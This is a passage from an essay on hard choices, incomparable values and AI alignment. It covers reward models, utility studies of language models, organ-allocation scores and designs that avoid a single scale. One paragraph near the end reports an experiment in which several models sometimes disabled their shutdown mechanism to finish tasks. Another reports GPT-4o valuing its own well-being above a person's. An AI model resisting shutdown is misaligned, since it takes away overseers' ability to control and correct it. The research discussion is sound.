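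The *untrustworthiness problem* is that we would distrust an agent that found every choice easy. If Sartre's student had felt no difficulty, we would think something was wrong with him. This is the weakest of the three problems, because it depends on how people feel about machines. Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary software decide for them without asking it to recognise hard choices.

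The *unreliability problem* arises when models are trained on human choices. Someone who picks Lisbon may already prefer it, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only while deliberating. The record of the choice is the same in each case. This problem is the most serious consequence for current practice, and the reward model for the patient's answers shows how it can distort a learned ranking.

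### Adding "cannot compare"

One remedy is to let annotators answer "cannot compare", but whether it works depends on how the developer treats that answer. Suppose the annotator gives it for both comparisons with B. If the developer leaves those comparisons out, the reward model can match her 95 per cent preference for A+ over A exactly. If the developer instead records them as ties, with half a win for each side, the predictions are 79 and 66 per cent, the same as with forced choices.

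Leaving the comparisons out doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the reward model will still rank B somewhere, perhaps by how closely B resembles answers that other annotators liked. The learner also has to be able to leave options unranked. The program that recovered two utility curves from a simulated person's choices could do this, and so could the group of reward models that Wang proposes.

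Wang doubts that the extra answer would work on a large scale. Few people know the difference between options they can't rank and options they find equally good, and explaining it takes careful conceptual work. Developers could train a small group of experts to make the distinction, but the experts wouldn't represent everybody else.

However, annotators may not need the distinction. They could answer "no preference", and the developer could then check for a tie by offering a slightly better version of one response. This takes an extra question for each such pair, and annotators might overuse "no preference" to avoid effort, as people may have done when they paid to defer decisions about lotteries.

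Letting people decline to choose could also improve the data when no values conflict. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who has a single utility function but can't detect small differences in utility. She never reports a false preference if she can decline when two options seem too close, but she will sometimes pick the worse one if she has to choose.

### Measuring the values of language models

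Researchers have also put forced choices to language models to find out what the models value. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented pairs in both orders to cancel out any tendency to favour the first option.

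They then fitted utilities with a close relative of the Bradley–Terry formula, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))).

The larger models' choices were surprisingly consistent. Fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle of preferences, whereas random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of them. The fitted utilities also predicted choices the researchers had left out of the fitting. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

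This is good evidence that one ranking predicts most of these models' answers, but much weaker evidence that the models have complete preferences. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, measuring how confidently and consistently a model chose across versions of the same question. By that measure, a student who instantly chose the war over his mother would have more complete preferences than one who hesitated. But the student, like a model, might just have learned to answer quickly when someone demands an answer. Wang adds that studies of this kind assume from the start that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Wang also doubts that a language model weighs anything in such a test, rather than playing the part of someone who does.

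The best-known results of *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve of the form

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

for each country, where *N* is the number of lives. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, about 10 American lives equalled one Japanese life. About 10 Christian lives equalled one atheist life, and the model valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

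Such ratios can look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If two countries have the same *a*, the ratio is exp(*g*/*a*), where *g* is the difference between their values of *b*. If *g* is 1.15, the exchange rate is about 10 to 1 when *a* is 0.5 and about 100 to 1 when *a* is 0.25. A model whose utilities depend less on the number of lives will therefore seem to value nationalities more unequally, even if its utilities for one life in each country are unchanged.

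Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's utilities depended on superficial details. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and wording, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software-engineering tasks. The utilities remained highly correlated. But the model had to choose one of two options in every check.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested GPT-4o with and without a forced choice. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries, presenting every pair in both orders. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it answered "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries received the same score.

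The experiment shows that the ranking of countries depended on the forced choice, but not that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Developers may have trained the model to give neutral answers to sensitive questions, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it might deny such preferences if asked directly. "No preference" could also mean either that the model values the options equally or that it has no ranking of them. Offering the neutral answer with unequal numbers of lives could separate these two meanings, because a model that values lives equally should prefer saving eleven people in one country to saving ten in another. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates, so they did not test the figure of 10 to 1 directly.

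In other experiments, they found similar instability in five models. They asked the models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In a simulated hiring task, asking the models for reasons before a rating strongly changed which of two cover letters they favoured, especially when one stressed long-term goals and the other short-term ones.

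Later studies confirm that the choices are orderly but raise doubts about what that order means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models' choices in four areas (religions, animals, countries and policies). The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for each of the 28 combinations of model and area. But the study's main finding was a gap between these utilities and how the models behaved. A stable ranking of answers to forced choices may therefore be a poor predictor of what a model will do.

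Deployment context can also change a model's preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that it altered models' rankings of countries, then extended the test to 50 outcomes in six areas, including some about the model itself, such as being shut down or replaced. To compare contexts, the paper set the utility of "no change" to zero in each one. This gives the utilities a common zero point, but they have a common unit only if choices are equally noisy in every context.

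Some developers now use language models to turn people's descriptions of their preferences into numbers, which makes the models' consistency more important. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether one stable utility function in dollars could reproduce such numbers, and found that the judgments were not consistent. The function was *quasi-linear*, meaning that an item is worth a fixed sum that adds to whatever money comes with it. A person's real trade-offs might not take this form either, but a program that assumes this form will be calculating with numbers that don't fit it.

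A newer approach estimates preferences and mistakes together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models fifteen economic tests and compares the results with the models' behaviour in strategic interactions. Its statistical model allows for *lapses*, in which the language model picks from the menu at random. This helps separate mistakes from preferences, but it can't represent unranked options. If lapses are equally likely on every question, they can't explain an annotator who is 95 per cent consistent between A+ and A but splits evenly when either is compared with B.

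### A benchmark for hard choices

The legal scholar Allan McCay argued in a 2025 article that researchers should test how well AI systems handle values too different in kind to measure with a single metric, and suggested a "Turing Test of incommensurability". In 2026 he proposed making this a benchmark to track whether systems improve. He thinks a system that excels at other tasks but can't rationally resolve conflicts between such values would be only "super-ish", and that this weakness could slow the automation of legal work, where justice may conflict with efficiency.

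A benchmark needs a standard for scoring answers, but if two options really are unranked, neither is correct, so counting correct picks makes no sense. A Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, avoids this problem by using human behaviour as the standard. But a language model could pass by writing convincingly about feeling torn. Wang notes that language models can already describe a choice as hard, and that predicting which choices people find hard is different from working out how the options compare.

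A more demanding benchmark could mix pairs that nearly everyone ranks, such as preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake, with pairs that people find equally good and pairs that they can't rank. It would accept "no preference" as an answer, then improve one option slightly and ask again. The system should choose correctly from the start on the pairs that nearly everyone ranks. After the improvement, it should choose the better option in the equally good pairs but still answer "no preference" for the unranked ones. Sorting the pairs into these groups would still require evidence from people, and forced choices alone would not be enough.

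## What a single scale leaves out, and whether choosing imposes one anyway

Most decision-making systems in use couldn't pass such a benchmark, because they calculate one total for each option and choose the option with the best total. Whether that matters depends partly on who chose the formula and who can inspect it.

### Who sets the weights

Engineers tune the weights in a self-driving car's planning software, and Wang notes that much of the research on such planners looks for ranges of weights that keep them reliable across driving conditions. But a planner might be equally reliable whether it passes cyclists at one metre or at one and a half, even though the closer pass puts them at more risk. The cyclists have no way to see the weights the engineers chose. Wang cites the view that the real ethics of self-driving lies in how ordinary driving distributes risk.

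For the American study of donated livers, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, used patient records from 2010 and 2011. One family of policies they simulated gives most patients a score,

*M* − λ × *D*,

where *M* measures the severity of the patient's liver disease, *D* is the distance in nautical miles from the donor's hospital, and λ is the number of points a patient loses for each mile. If λ is 0, the sickest patient in the country gets the first offer. Now take two invented patients. Xavier has a severity of 30 and is 400 miles away, while Yolanda has a severity of 25 and is 100 miles away. He is 5 points sicker and 300 miles farther away, so he comes first if λ is below 1/60.

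Once somebody has chosen λ, this policy ranks patients as mechanically as the car ranks paths. The researchers left that choice to policymakers. For each policy, they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distances and how sick the recipients were. They then plotted the trade-offs and put the results on a public website. The liver study therefore still uses a single scale, but the people who choose it can see what each choice would do, and everyone else can check.

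### What disappears from the total

A total score doesn't show which options the decision-makers couldn't rank. Suppose a committee considers any λ from 0.01 to 0.02 reasonable. At 0.01 Xavier leads Yolanda by 26 to 24, and at 0.02 he trails by 22 to 23, so the committee can't rank them. But it has to enter one number, and if it enters 0.015, Xavier wins by 24 to 23.5. A third patient, Zoe, is as sick as Xavier but 20 miles nearer, so she beats him by 0.3 at the same λ. Zoe's lead over Xavier is smaller than his lead over Yolanda, even though every λ in the committee's range puts Zoe ahead of Xavier and the committee has no ranking of Xavier and Yolanda.

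One version of the policy rounds distances to the nearest 50 miles, so that trivial differences in location don't decide who gets a liver. Rounding would eliminate Zoe's lead and leave Xavier's lead over Yolanda unchanged. A better remedy is for the committee to publish its range along with the λ it picked, so that anyone can work out which patients it couldn't rank.

Priorities that no amount of another good can outweigh are also hard to express as a weighted sum. The philosopher James Griffin, whose terms the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, says that one value "trumps" another if any amount of the first is worth more than any amount of the second. He calls a weaker relation "discontinuity", under which, for example, enough of one value outranks any amount of the other. The liver policy contains a limited priority of this sort. Patients in the most urgent categories, Status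 1A and 1B, get offers before everyone else if they are within 600 miles, whatever the others' scores. *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (Lin, 2025) proposes a similar limit. Its rule maximises the expected benefit of transplants, but does not allow a patient at high risk of dying soon to be passed over for a marginal or uncertain gain.

No utility function can represent a lexical order over continuous quantities, but a score can imitate the liver rule. Severity scores stop at 40, so giving the most urgent patients 100 extra points would put them first. However, those points would not measure a trade-off. With λ at 0.015, reading them as one would imply that urgent status is worth a journey of 6,667 miles, which nobody on the committee has to believe.

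Sometimes people object to having a price at all. Joseph Raz imagines a person who is indignant at being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In his view, the person is indignant because they believe companionship and money are incommensurable, not because they rank companionship higher. He thinks people need to believe in this incommensurability to be capable of companionship. Chang objects that incommensurability then seems to depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Even so, Raz identifies something that behaviour may not show. An assistant that had set its user's price at $2 million would turn down $1 million, as she would, but she might be dismayed to learn that it refused only because the offer was too low.

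A ranking also omits the reasons behind it. Two annotators may both prefer a short, frank answer to a long, evasive one, the first because it is frank and the second because it is short. Their choices look the same in the data, but the two will disagree when choosing between a long, frank answer and a short, evasive one. Spizzirri argues more broadly that someone who picks one answer over another may be expressing an ethical commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, or may be trying to influence the system's future output. He argues that no amount of further data on behaviour resolves this, because data show what people chose and not what they ought to choose. This argument treats two different problems as one. A developer can often discover a misunderstanding by explaining the answers and asking again, but can't learn from any record of choices whether a sincere and informed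 commitment is right.

Alignment research often skips the reasons. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Their sample exaggerates the reliance on preferences, because they drew it from papers that cite four influential works on training language models and other systems, largely from human preferences. The lack of definitions is harder to attribute to the sample, since they kept only papers that treated values as a central concern. They also warn that people may have fewer ways to contest a system's values as language models replace human annotators. An annotator can explain why she chose an answer, and others can dispute her reasons.

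Finally, a single scale can leave nobody responsible for the trade-off. After an accident with a self-driving car, investigators might find that a team tuned the planner's weights for reliability but that nobody decided how much risk cyclists should bear, even though the weights affect that risk.

Wang also worries that when a machine chooses at random between unranked options, this breaks the causal link between its internal state and what it does, which partly releases it from accountability. Wang acknowledges that most philosophers doubt an AI agent can be accountable in the first place. Whoever decided that the machine should choose at random is still accountable for that decision.

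### The case for a single scale

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis, which converts a policy's effects into money and adds them up, can accept much of this and still prefer a single scale. They argue that officials who avoid one make worse trade-offs without noticing. Suppose a road authority spends $20 million on a bridge barrier that will prevent one death, and turns down improvements to five junctions, each of which would cost $4 million and also prevent one death. For the same money, it could have saved four more people. If it had funded every project costing up to $10 million per death prevented and rejected the rest, it would have improved the junctions instead of building the barrier.

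A scale also lets people see what to object to, and American lung transplants are an example. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network runs the country's transplant system. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues describe how its committees draft rules, put them out for public comment and submit them to a board. The researchers helped one committee replace the old classes of lung patients with a single score, partly by plotting how different weights would change the results. The score has ranked patients for every lung from a deceased donor since March 2023.

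The weights are public. Of 100 points, 25 are for how urgently a patient needs a transplant, 25 for expected survival afterwards, 20 for being a child, 10 for efficient placement, and 5 each for blood type, height, immune sensitivity and having donated an organ.

Patients with blood type O can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, and simulations had predicted that the new lung allocation score would help them. In the score's first three months, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while transplants for every other blood type rose. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) traces the false prediction to an error in the simulation, which had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. The committee proposed new points for blood type.

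| Patient's blood type | Share of donors who are compatible | Original points | Proposed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5.000 |
| B | 62% | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 86% | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The board approved a change on 22 September 2023, and it took effect five days later, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. Type O transplants then rose, as OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* reports. The correction took effect less than seven months after the score came into use. It would be hard to correct a car's weights that quickly if only its manufacturer knew them.

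The same episode shows that published weights mean little without the scales they multiply. Blood type keeps its weight of 5 under the proposal, yet a type O patient's lead over a type AB patient grows elevenfold. The original formula converted the share of incompatible donors into points along such a steep curve that type O patients got less than a tenth of the 5 points available. This dependence on scale is a problem for methods that ask people how important one criterion is compared with another, such as the rating exercise described in OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines*. Someone who says that blood type matters as much as height hasn't said how many points a type O patient should get.

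The committee could also see that the result was a mistake because it remembered what the points were for. The older rules had generally put patients with the donor's own blood type first. The new points were meant to give patients who are hard to match a fair chance, so a fall in type O transplants counted against the new points. The score doesn't record that purpose, so someone who had only the score could not have known that a fall from 308 to 276 was a mistake. The system also makes some decisions without the score. It removes most patients with an incompatible blood type before it ranks anyone, because no number of points could make the organ safe for them.

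### Does every choice reveal a weight?

Some defenders of a single scale go further and say that people can't avoid having one. Their standard example is the *value of a statistical life*. If a safety measure costs each of 100,000 drivers $40 and lowers each driver's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, it should prevent about one death for $4 million. The life is "statistical" because nobody knows whose it will be. The argument runs:

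1. Anyone who has to decide on the measure either pays for it or doesn't.
2. Paying gives up money for a lower risk of death, and not paying keeps the money and accepts the risk.
3. People who take one thing and forgo another value what they take at least as much as what they forgo.
4. Therefore every such decision puts a price on a statistical life.

Bontempi reasons similarly about the machine that prescribes cancer treatment. Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny, since doing nothing also has consequences. But even if premise 3 is true, one decision only bounds the price, just as the Naples driver's choice of car only bounded her loss ratio. An authority that pays $4 million to prevent one death, and later refuses to pay $20 million to prevent another when it could have, may have no view about which figure in between is right.

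Observing more decisions can narrow the range, but the narrower range may reflect the budget and not anyone's values. Suppose the road authority spends its money well. With $20 million it improves the five junctions and leaves out the bridge barrier. With $40 million it builds the barrier too, so an observer would conclude that it now values a life at $20 million or more, even though the officials' views haven't changed. A defender can rightly say that whoever set the budget was weighing lives against schools and tax cuts, but that decision also gives only a bound.

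Premise 3 fails when people pick without a preference. If an official can't rank the barrier against a new library but has to choose one, choosing the barrier doesn't show that she values it at least as much. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes optimising from maximising. To optimise is to choose an option at least as good as every other, which is impossible if the best candidates are unranked. To maximise, in his sense, is to choose an option that isn't worse than any other, which the official can do without a price.

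Donald Regan thinks such a choice would make no sense to the person making it. Without an adequate reason, he says, it would be "something that happened to the agent rather than something she did". Raz replies that she has good reasons for the barrier and good reasons for the library, and that she chooses between them by exercising her will. Regan seems to ask too much. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins has no reason to take that one instead of the other, but taking it is still something she does.

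Spizzirri argues that a system that has found its Pareto-optimal policies still has to act on one, and that it has only three ways to choose, all of them bad. It can use a hidden weighting, which brings the common scale back. It can ask a human every time, which is impractical on a large scale. Or it can pick arbitrarily, which Spizzirri says abandons any claim to be aligned. That last claim is too strong, because if people's values permit either of two options, a system that picks one of them does nothing those values forbid. But the system mustn't pick arbitrarily from the whole Pareto set, because people do rank some of the options in it.

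The same reply applies to McCay, who asks how we could align an agent that must choose between outcomes it can't compare on a shared scale. People can rank some of those outcomes without a shared scale, and if the rest are unranked, a system that picks one of them hasn't reasoned badly. This objection doesn't affect McCay's practical suggestion, which is to build models that recognise when they face such a choice and to develop mechanisms for dealing with it.

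Picking does become a problem when people do it repeatedly. Officials who pick afresh each time may fund the $20 million barrier one year and reject a $4 million junction the next. They can prevent this by agreeing on a figure within the range they consider reasonable, much as a country agrees to drive on one side of the road. The figure is useful because everyone applies it, even if another would have been just as defensible. Their choices then reflect a price they adopted rather than one they already had.

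### Trading down from A+ to A

Another argument is that people who leave options unranked can be exploited. Suppose a booking agent acts for the traveller who couldn't rank Barcelona (B) against Lisbon, either at full price (A) or with a hotel discount (A+).

1. The agent holds A+. It doesn't rank A+ against B, so it may swap A+ for B.
2. It doesn't rank B against A either, so it may then swap B for A.
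3. It now holds A, which is worse by its own ranking than the A+ it started with.
4. Rational preferences never permit such a loss.
5. Therefore rational preferences are complete.

The losses could also continue, in what philosophers call a money pump. If a website charges a small fee for each swap, the agent only compares its current city with the other city plus one more fee, and a small fee doesn't settle which is better. After a hundred swaps, the agent could be back to its original city, having paid a hundred fees.

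The steps show only that the agent *may* make these swaps. An agent with cyclic preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, wants every swap and will pay for each one. But an agent with unranked options doesn't prefer any of the swaps and can turn them all down. If it keeps what it has until someone offers something better, it never ends up with anything worse.

This would make the agent stubborn, and a person may have good reasons to move between unranked options. John Broome notes that somebody who switches careers may simply have changed her mind. He sees a puzzle only if she doesn't repudiate her earlier choice. Nien-hê Hsieh adds that constant switching defeats the purpose of a career, which needs commitment to succeed. These replies work well for careers but less well for holidays, because a traveller can rebook a holiday several times without spoiling it.

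A more general solution is for the agent never to accept an option worse than one it has given up. It can swap discounted Lisbon for Barcelona, but must then refuse Lisbon at full price. It must also refuse to pay fees to return to where it started. The rule doesn't implicitly rank the two cities, because the agent can still go back to discounted Lisbon if the swap is free. This defeats the argument, because the preferences are faulted in premise 4 for permitting a loss that the agent can avoid without completing them.

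Chang suggests that past choices can also matter because a person can commit to one of several options that are on a par, and so create a new reason in its favour. Anders Herlitz objects that accounts with such a second step break a basic rule of consistency, under which an option that is acceptable in a large menu stays acceptable in any smaller menu that includes it. These accounts can therefore leave a person open to a money pump again, though he thinks further conditions on the second step might prevent this.

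Under any rule that takes the past into account, two agents with the same preferences and the same offer may act differently because one of them once held the discounted holiday and the other didn't. People who think that only future consequences matter will find this irrational, but most of us accept that a promise can have the same effect. A more practical difficulty is that the agent has to remember its past choices. A booking agent that starts each session with no record of the last one can give up the discount on Monday and buy the full-price holiday on Tuesday without making a mistake in either session.

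## Aligning a system without a single scale

A booking agent that remembers what it has given up can leave two cities unranked without losing anything. It still has to book one of them, and it should be able to recognise which choices people have left open. Researchers have proposed several designs meant to respect people's values without first reducing them to one number. Each drops something a single scale requires, but all still depend on some kind of measurement or judgement.

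### A separate reward for each value

A system can learn a list of rewards, one for each value, instead of a single total. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) use such lists to serve users who disagree. They assume that people largely agree about what each value means but differ over how much it matters. Their program therefore learns one list of rewards for everybody and a separate set of weights for each group of similar users.

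The program learns from comparisons. A user of a self-driving car might compare two trips and say that one was safer, the other was more comfortable, and they prefer the safer one overall. The program fits rewards to such answers with the Bradley–Terry formula. It puts each user in the group whose weights best predict that user's overall preferences, adjusts the rewards and weights, and repeats. It also trains a policy that takes the weights as an input, so a developer can change how much comfort matters without reteaching the car what comfort is.

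Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on two sets of simulated users: 15 firefighters who balanced professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and 28 car users who weighed safety, comfort and reaching the destination. On comparisons held back from training, a group's ranking differed from its members' rankings about 3 per cent of the time for the firefighters and 9 per cent for the car users. An earlier algorithm that learns reward lists but not groups had error rates of about 8 and 11 per cent. The new program was much less accurate about what some values meant. Its rewards for comfort matched the users' comparisons only 75 per cent of the time, although all 28 car users meant the same thing by comfort.

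The averages may also hide a badly served minority. If 14 of the firefighters agreed completely with their group and the fifteenth disagreed with it on half the comparisons, the average error would still be about 3 per cent. In the car test, the users had 14 different sets of weights, but the program sorted them into only four to six groups, so some users got weights that didn't exactly match their own.

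Within each group, the method still uses a weighted sum, and no weighted sum would select the speed rule that scored 4 for both safety and punctuality. The simulated users all ranked options by weighted sums too, so the tests don't show how the method would serve someone who wants a tolerable result on every criterion. Users could only answer that they preferred one option or were indifferent, so someone who couldn't rank two trips would have had to call them equally good.

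The method avoids placing different users on one scale of satisfaction. It measures how far apart two users or groups are by counting the pairs of options they rank differently, much as the Kendall tau distance does.

### A group of models that must agree

Wang proposes a design that can leave options unranked. It builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea that several ways of weighing the same criteria may be permissible. The system contains several reward models, each an ordinary weighted sum with slightly different weights. The system ranks an option first if every model scores it highest, and marks the choice as hard if the models disagree.

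In the example of the annotator who couldn't rank a frank answer to a patient (A) against a gentle one (B), suppose the system scores each answer for frankness and gentleness. The improved answer, A+, explains a confusing term and so gains half a point for frankness. One model gives frankness 60 per cent of the weight and the other gives it 40 per cent.

| Answer | Frankness | Gentleness | Total with 60% on frankness | Total with 40% on frankness |
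|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| A+ | 7.5 | 4 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 5.2 | 5.8 |

Both models rank A+ above A, so the system does too. They rank A and B in opposite orders, and replacing A with A+ does not change this, because the second model gives B 5.8 and A+ only 5.4. A single model with equal weights would have scored A and B at 5.5 each, and the same small improvement would have put A+ ahead of B. With two models, the frank answer needs a frankness score above 8.5 before both rank it above B.

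The system still needs numbers for frankness and gentleness, and somebody has to decide how far apart the weights should be. If the models give frankness weights of 52 and 48 per cent, they rank A and B differently but both rank A+ above B. The range of weights therefore determines how large an improvement must be to settle a hard choice, and a very wide range would make almost every choice hard.

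The design also could never treat a frank answer and a gentle one as exactly equally good. Wang says that the models will all rate two options equally when the options are identical. But with these two criteria and two different weightings, options can tie under both weightings only if they have the same score for frankness and the same score for gentleness. A developer could reduce this problem by varying only the weights that people consider unsettled. For instance, the models could share a fixed exchange rate between minutes and money but weight safety differently.

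A more serious difficulty is that reward models can also disagree because of errors in training. Wang distinguishes the proposal from *robust optimisation*, which assumes that there is one correct set of weights and that the designer doesn't know it, whereas the proposal assumes that no set is uniquely correct. This difference in interpretation doesn't show up in the models' output. Two models that disagree because one has learned a bad estimate produce the same signal as two that represent different permissible weightings, so the signal is useful only if the developer knows why the models disagree.

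Wang presents the design as a concept, doesn't test it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. The program that recovered two utility curves from a simulated person's choices is somewhat encouraging, though the test was easy.

### Absolute priority for one criterion

People don't want some requirements to be weighed against other goals at all. Benavoli and colleagues, for example, want a system to obey a shutdown command no matter what it could achieve by carrying on. A weighted sum can't guarantee this. Suppose that obeying adds 25 to the system's total and each unfinished task is worth up to 10. With two tasks left, ignoring the command gains at most 20, so the system shuts down, but with three it could gain 30, so it keeps working. A larger bonus only increases the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus would guarantee obedience but make the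 system useless, because every obedient action would have infinite value and the system couldn't tell good work from bad.

One alternative to a single scale is a lexicographic utility, a list whose first entry records whether the system obeys and whose second records how well it does its task. The second entry matters only when the first entries are equal. Obeying and achieving nothing, (1, 0), therefore ranks above disobeying and completing three tasks, (0, 30). Among obedient actions, (1, 7) ranks above (1, 2), so the system still has a reason to work well.

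The first entry has to depend on the command, since the system should shut down when told to and keep running otherwise. Benavoli and colleagues point out that training data can easily obscure this dependence. If the data record people's preferences but not the command, the system learns whichever preference was more common, and may then resist every shutdown or switch itself off when nobody has asked. They think it is more sensible to build the priority into the system and learn only the value of the tasks from data.

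A written instruction doesn't appear to provide the same guarantee. In an experiment that Benavoli and colleagues describe, researchers warned language models that starting the next task would lead to a shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers usually intend to take precedence over a user's messages. The experiment didn't test lexicographic utilities, but it shows that labelling an instruction as more important doesn't make a system treat it that way.

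Strict priority works badly when the top criterion is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot that must never kill anyone might refuse to drive out for coffee, just as a person who gave safety strict priority would. If the robot had to go, it would take the route with the lowest estimated risk, even if another route were an hour shorter and raised the risk by only one in a trillion. Because two risk estimates are hardly ever exactly equal, the robot would almost never consider time, and tiny errors in the estimates would often decide the route.

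Having the robot ignore small differences in risk, an obvious remedy, can make its preferences cyclic. Suppose the nearest café has the worst coffee and carries no risk, a second has better coffee and a risk of 0.8 in a million, and a third has the best coffee and a risk of 1.6 in a million. If the robot ignores differences below one in a million, it prefers the second café to the nearest and the third to the second. But the third and the nearest differ in risk by 1.6 in a million, so it prefers the nearest to the third.

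Treating every risk below two in a million as zero avoids the cycle. But if a company's robots made a million trips to the third café, they would probably kill somebody, even though every robot had treated the risk as zero. Whoever sets the cut-off also decides how much danger is acceptable for the sake of better coffee, which is the trade-off the strict priority was supposed to rule out.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects. When an aircraft's autopilot switches off, a qualified pilot takes over. This is a good reason to start with shutdown, but their model assumes the system knows whether somebody has given the command. A system that could only estimate the probability of a command, and gave obedience strict priority, might keep checking for one it had missed and never get to its task.

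### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align a system with the norms of its social role, such as that of an assistant, rather than with anyone's preferences. The people affected would negotiate those norms.

A role can settle questions that a general instruction leaves open. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who asks a system for the answers to a take-home exam. A system told only to be helpful could give the answers so the student passes, refuse so the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. If the system is a tutor, the norms of tutoring rule out giving the answers. A teacher can check whether the system followed those norms without measuring how much the student wanted to pass or how far the system's values are from anyone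 else's.

Somebody still has to judge whether a case falls under a norm. Edelman and colleagues mention automated moderators that apply a rule against slurs so rigidly that they ban members of minorities who have reclaimed the words, which defeats the rule's purpose. One remedy they discuss is for the system to work out which rule the people concerned could justify to one another. They also cite work on programs that learn norms by observing collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. This could help a system discover unwritten norms. But they warn against mistaking trends for norms, since even a habit that everyone shares may not be one.

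Wang objects that norms conflict too. A tutor should be honest about a weak essay but also encourage the student who wrote it. If neither a blunt comment nor a gentle one serves the role better, and they aren't equally good, the tutor faces the same kind of hard choice as before. Wang concludes that the proposal therefore fails, and adds that such approaches tend to rely on experts, which makes them less democratic than learning from many people's preferences.

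The objection shows that role norms don't remove hard choices, but "blocks" is too strong, because a tutor that makes either of two permitted comments has done nothing wrong. It would need an exact weighting of honesty against encouragement only if it had to find the single best comment. A role can also include a norm for hard cases, just as hospitals tell junior doctors when to call a consultant.

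### Recording the reasons

Rankings leave out people's reasons. Written principles can express reasons, but Edelman and colleagues think they leave too much unspecified. The principle "be helpful", for example, doesn't define helpfulness or how it relates to safety. When developers add "but be safe" after an accident, they can't predict whether the system will become safer or just refuse every medical question.

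They call their alternative *thick models of value*. Such a model restricts what can count as a value without specifying which values people should hold, as a grammar restricts how sentences are formed but not what opinions they express. One possible restriction is that a value must be part of living well, not just a means to something else, which would exclude acquiring wealth. Another is that people must be able to justify it to each other. A model might also record why someone holds a value, for example that they value honesty because it makes trust possible. If a user asks for help with healthy living, an assistant with such a model could ask whether they want joy in physical activity or better test results, since the two may call for different advice.

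*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, by Edelman and colleagues, describes the most developed example, a method called *moral graph elicitation*. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some people who at first wanted to tell her not to do it, because of the Bible, decided on reflection that she should have opportunities to consult trusted mentors with more life experience. People on the other side of the debate might accept this criterion.

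Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. Their judgements form a network, the moral graph, and an algorithm uses it to identify the wisest values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't selected.

This result is encouraging evidence that people would accept such a process. It doesn't show that the winning values are the wisest or that a system trained on them behaves well. A person or a machine also still has to judge which ChatGPT reply best serves the winning values, and this may be hard if two of those values favour different replies.

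The graph needs no unit of wisdom, because participants only compare values in pairs. But pooled comparisons can form a cycle, as majority preferences between three responses did, and the developers must choose an algorithm to turn the graph into a result. In criticizing written principles, Edelman and colleagues warn that a long conversation with an AI system makes it hard to separate what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. This criticism applies equally to values that emerge from an interview with a language model.

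Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The applications they list, from personal assistants to economic contracts and democratic regulation, are therefore mostly a research programme. Even a complete record of a person's reasons might not settle a choice. Sartre's student could explain exactly why his mother mattered and why the war did, and those reasons made his choice hard.

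### Who should settle a hard choice

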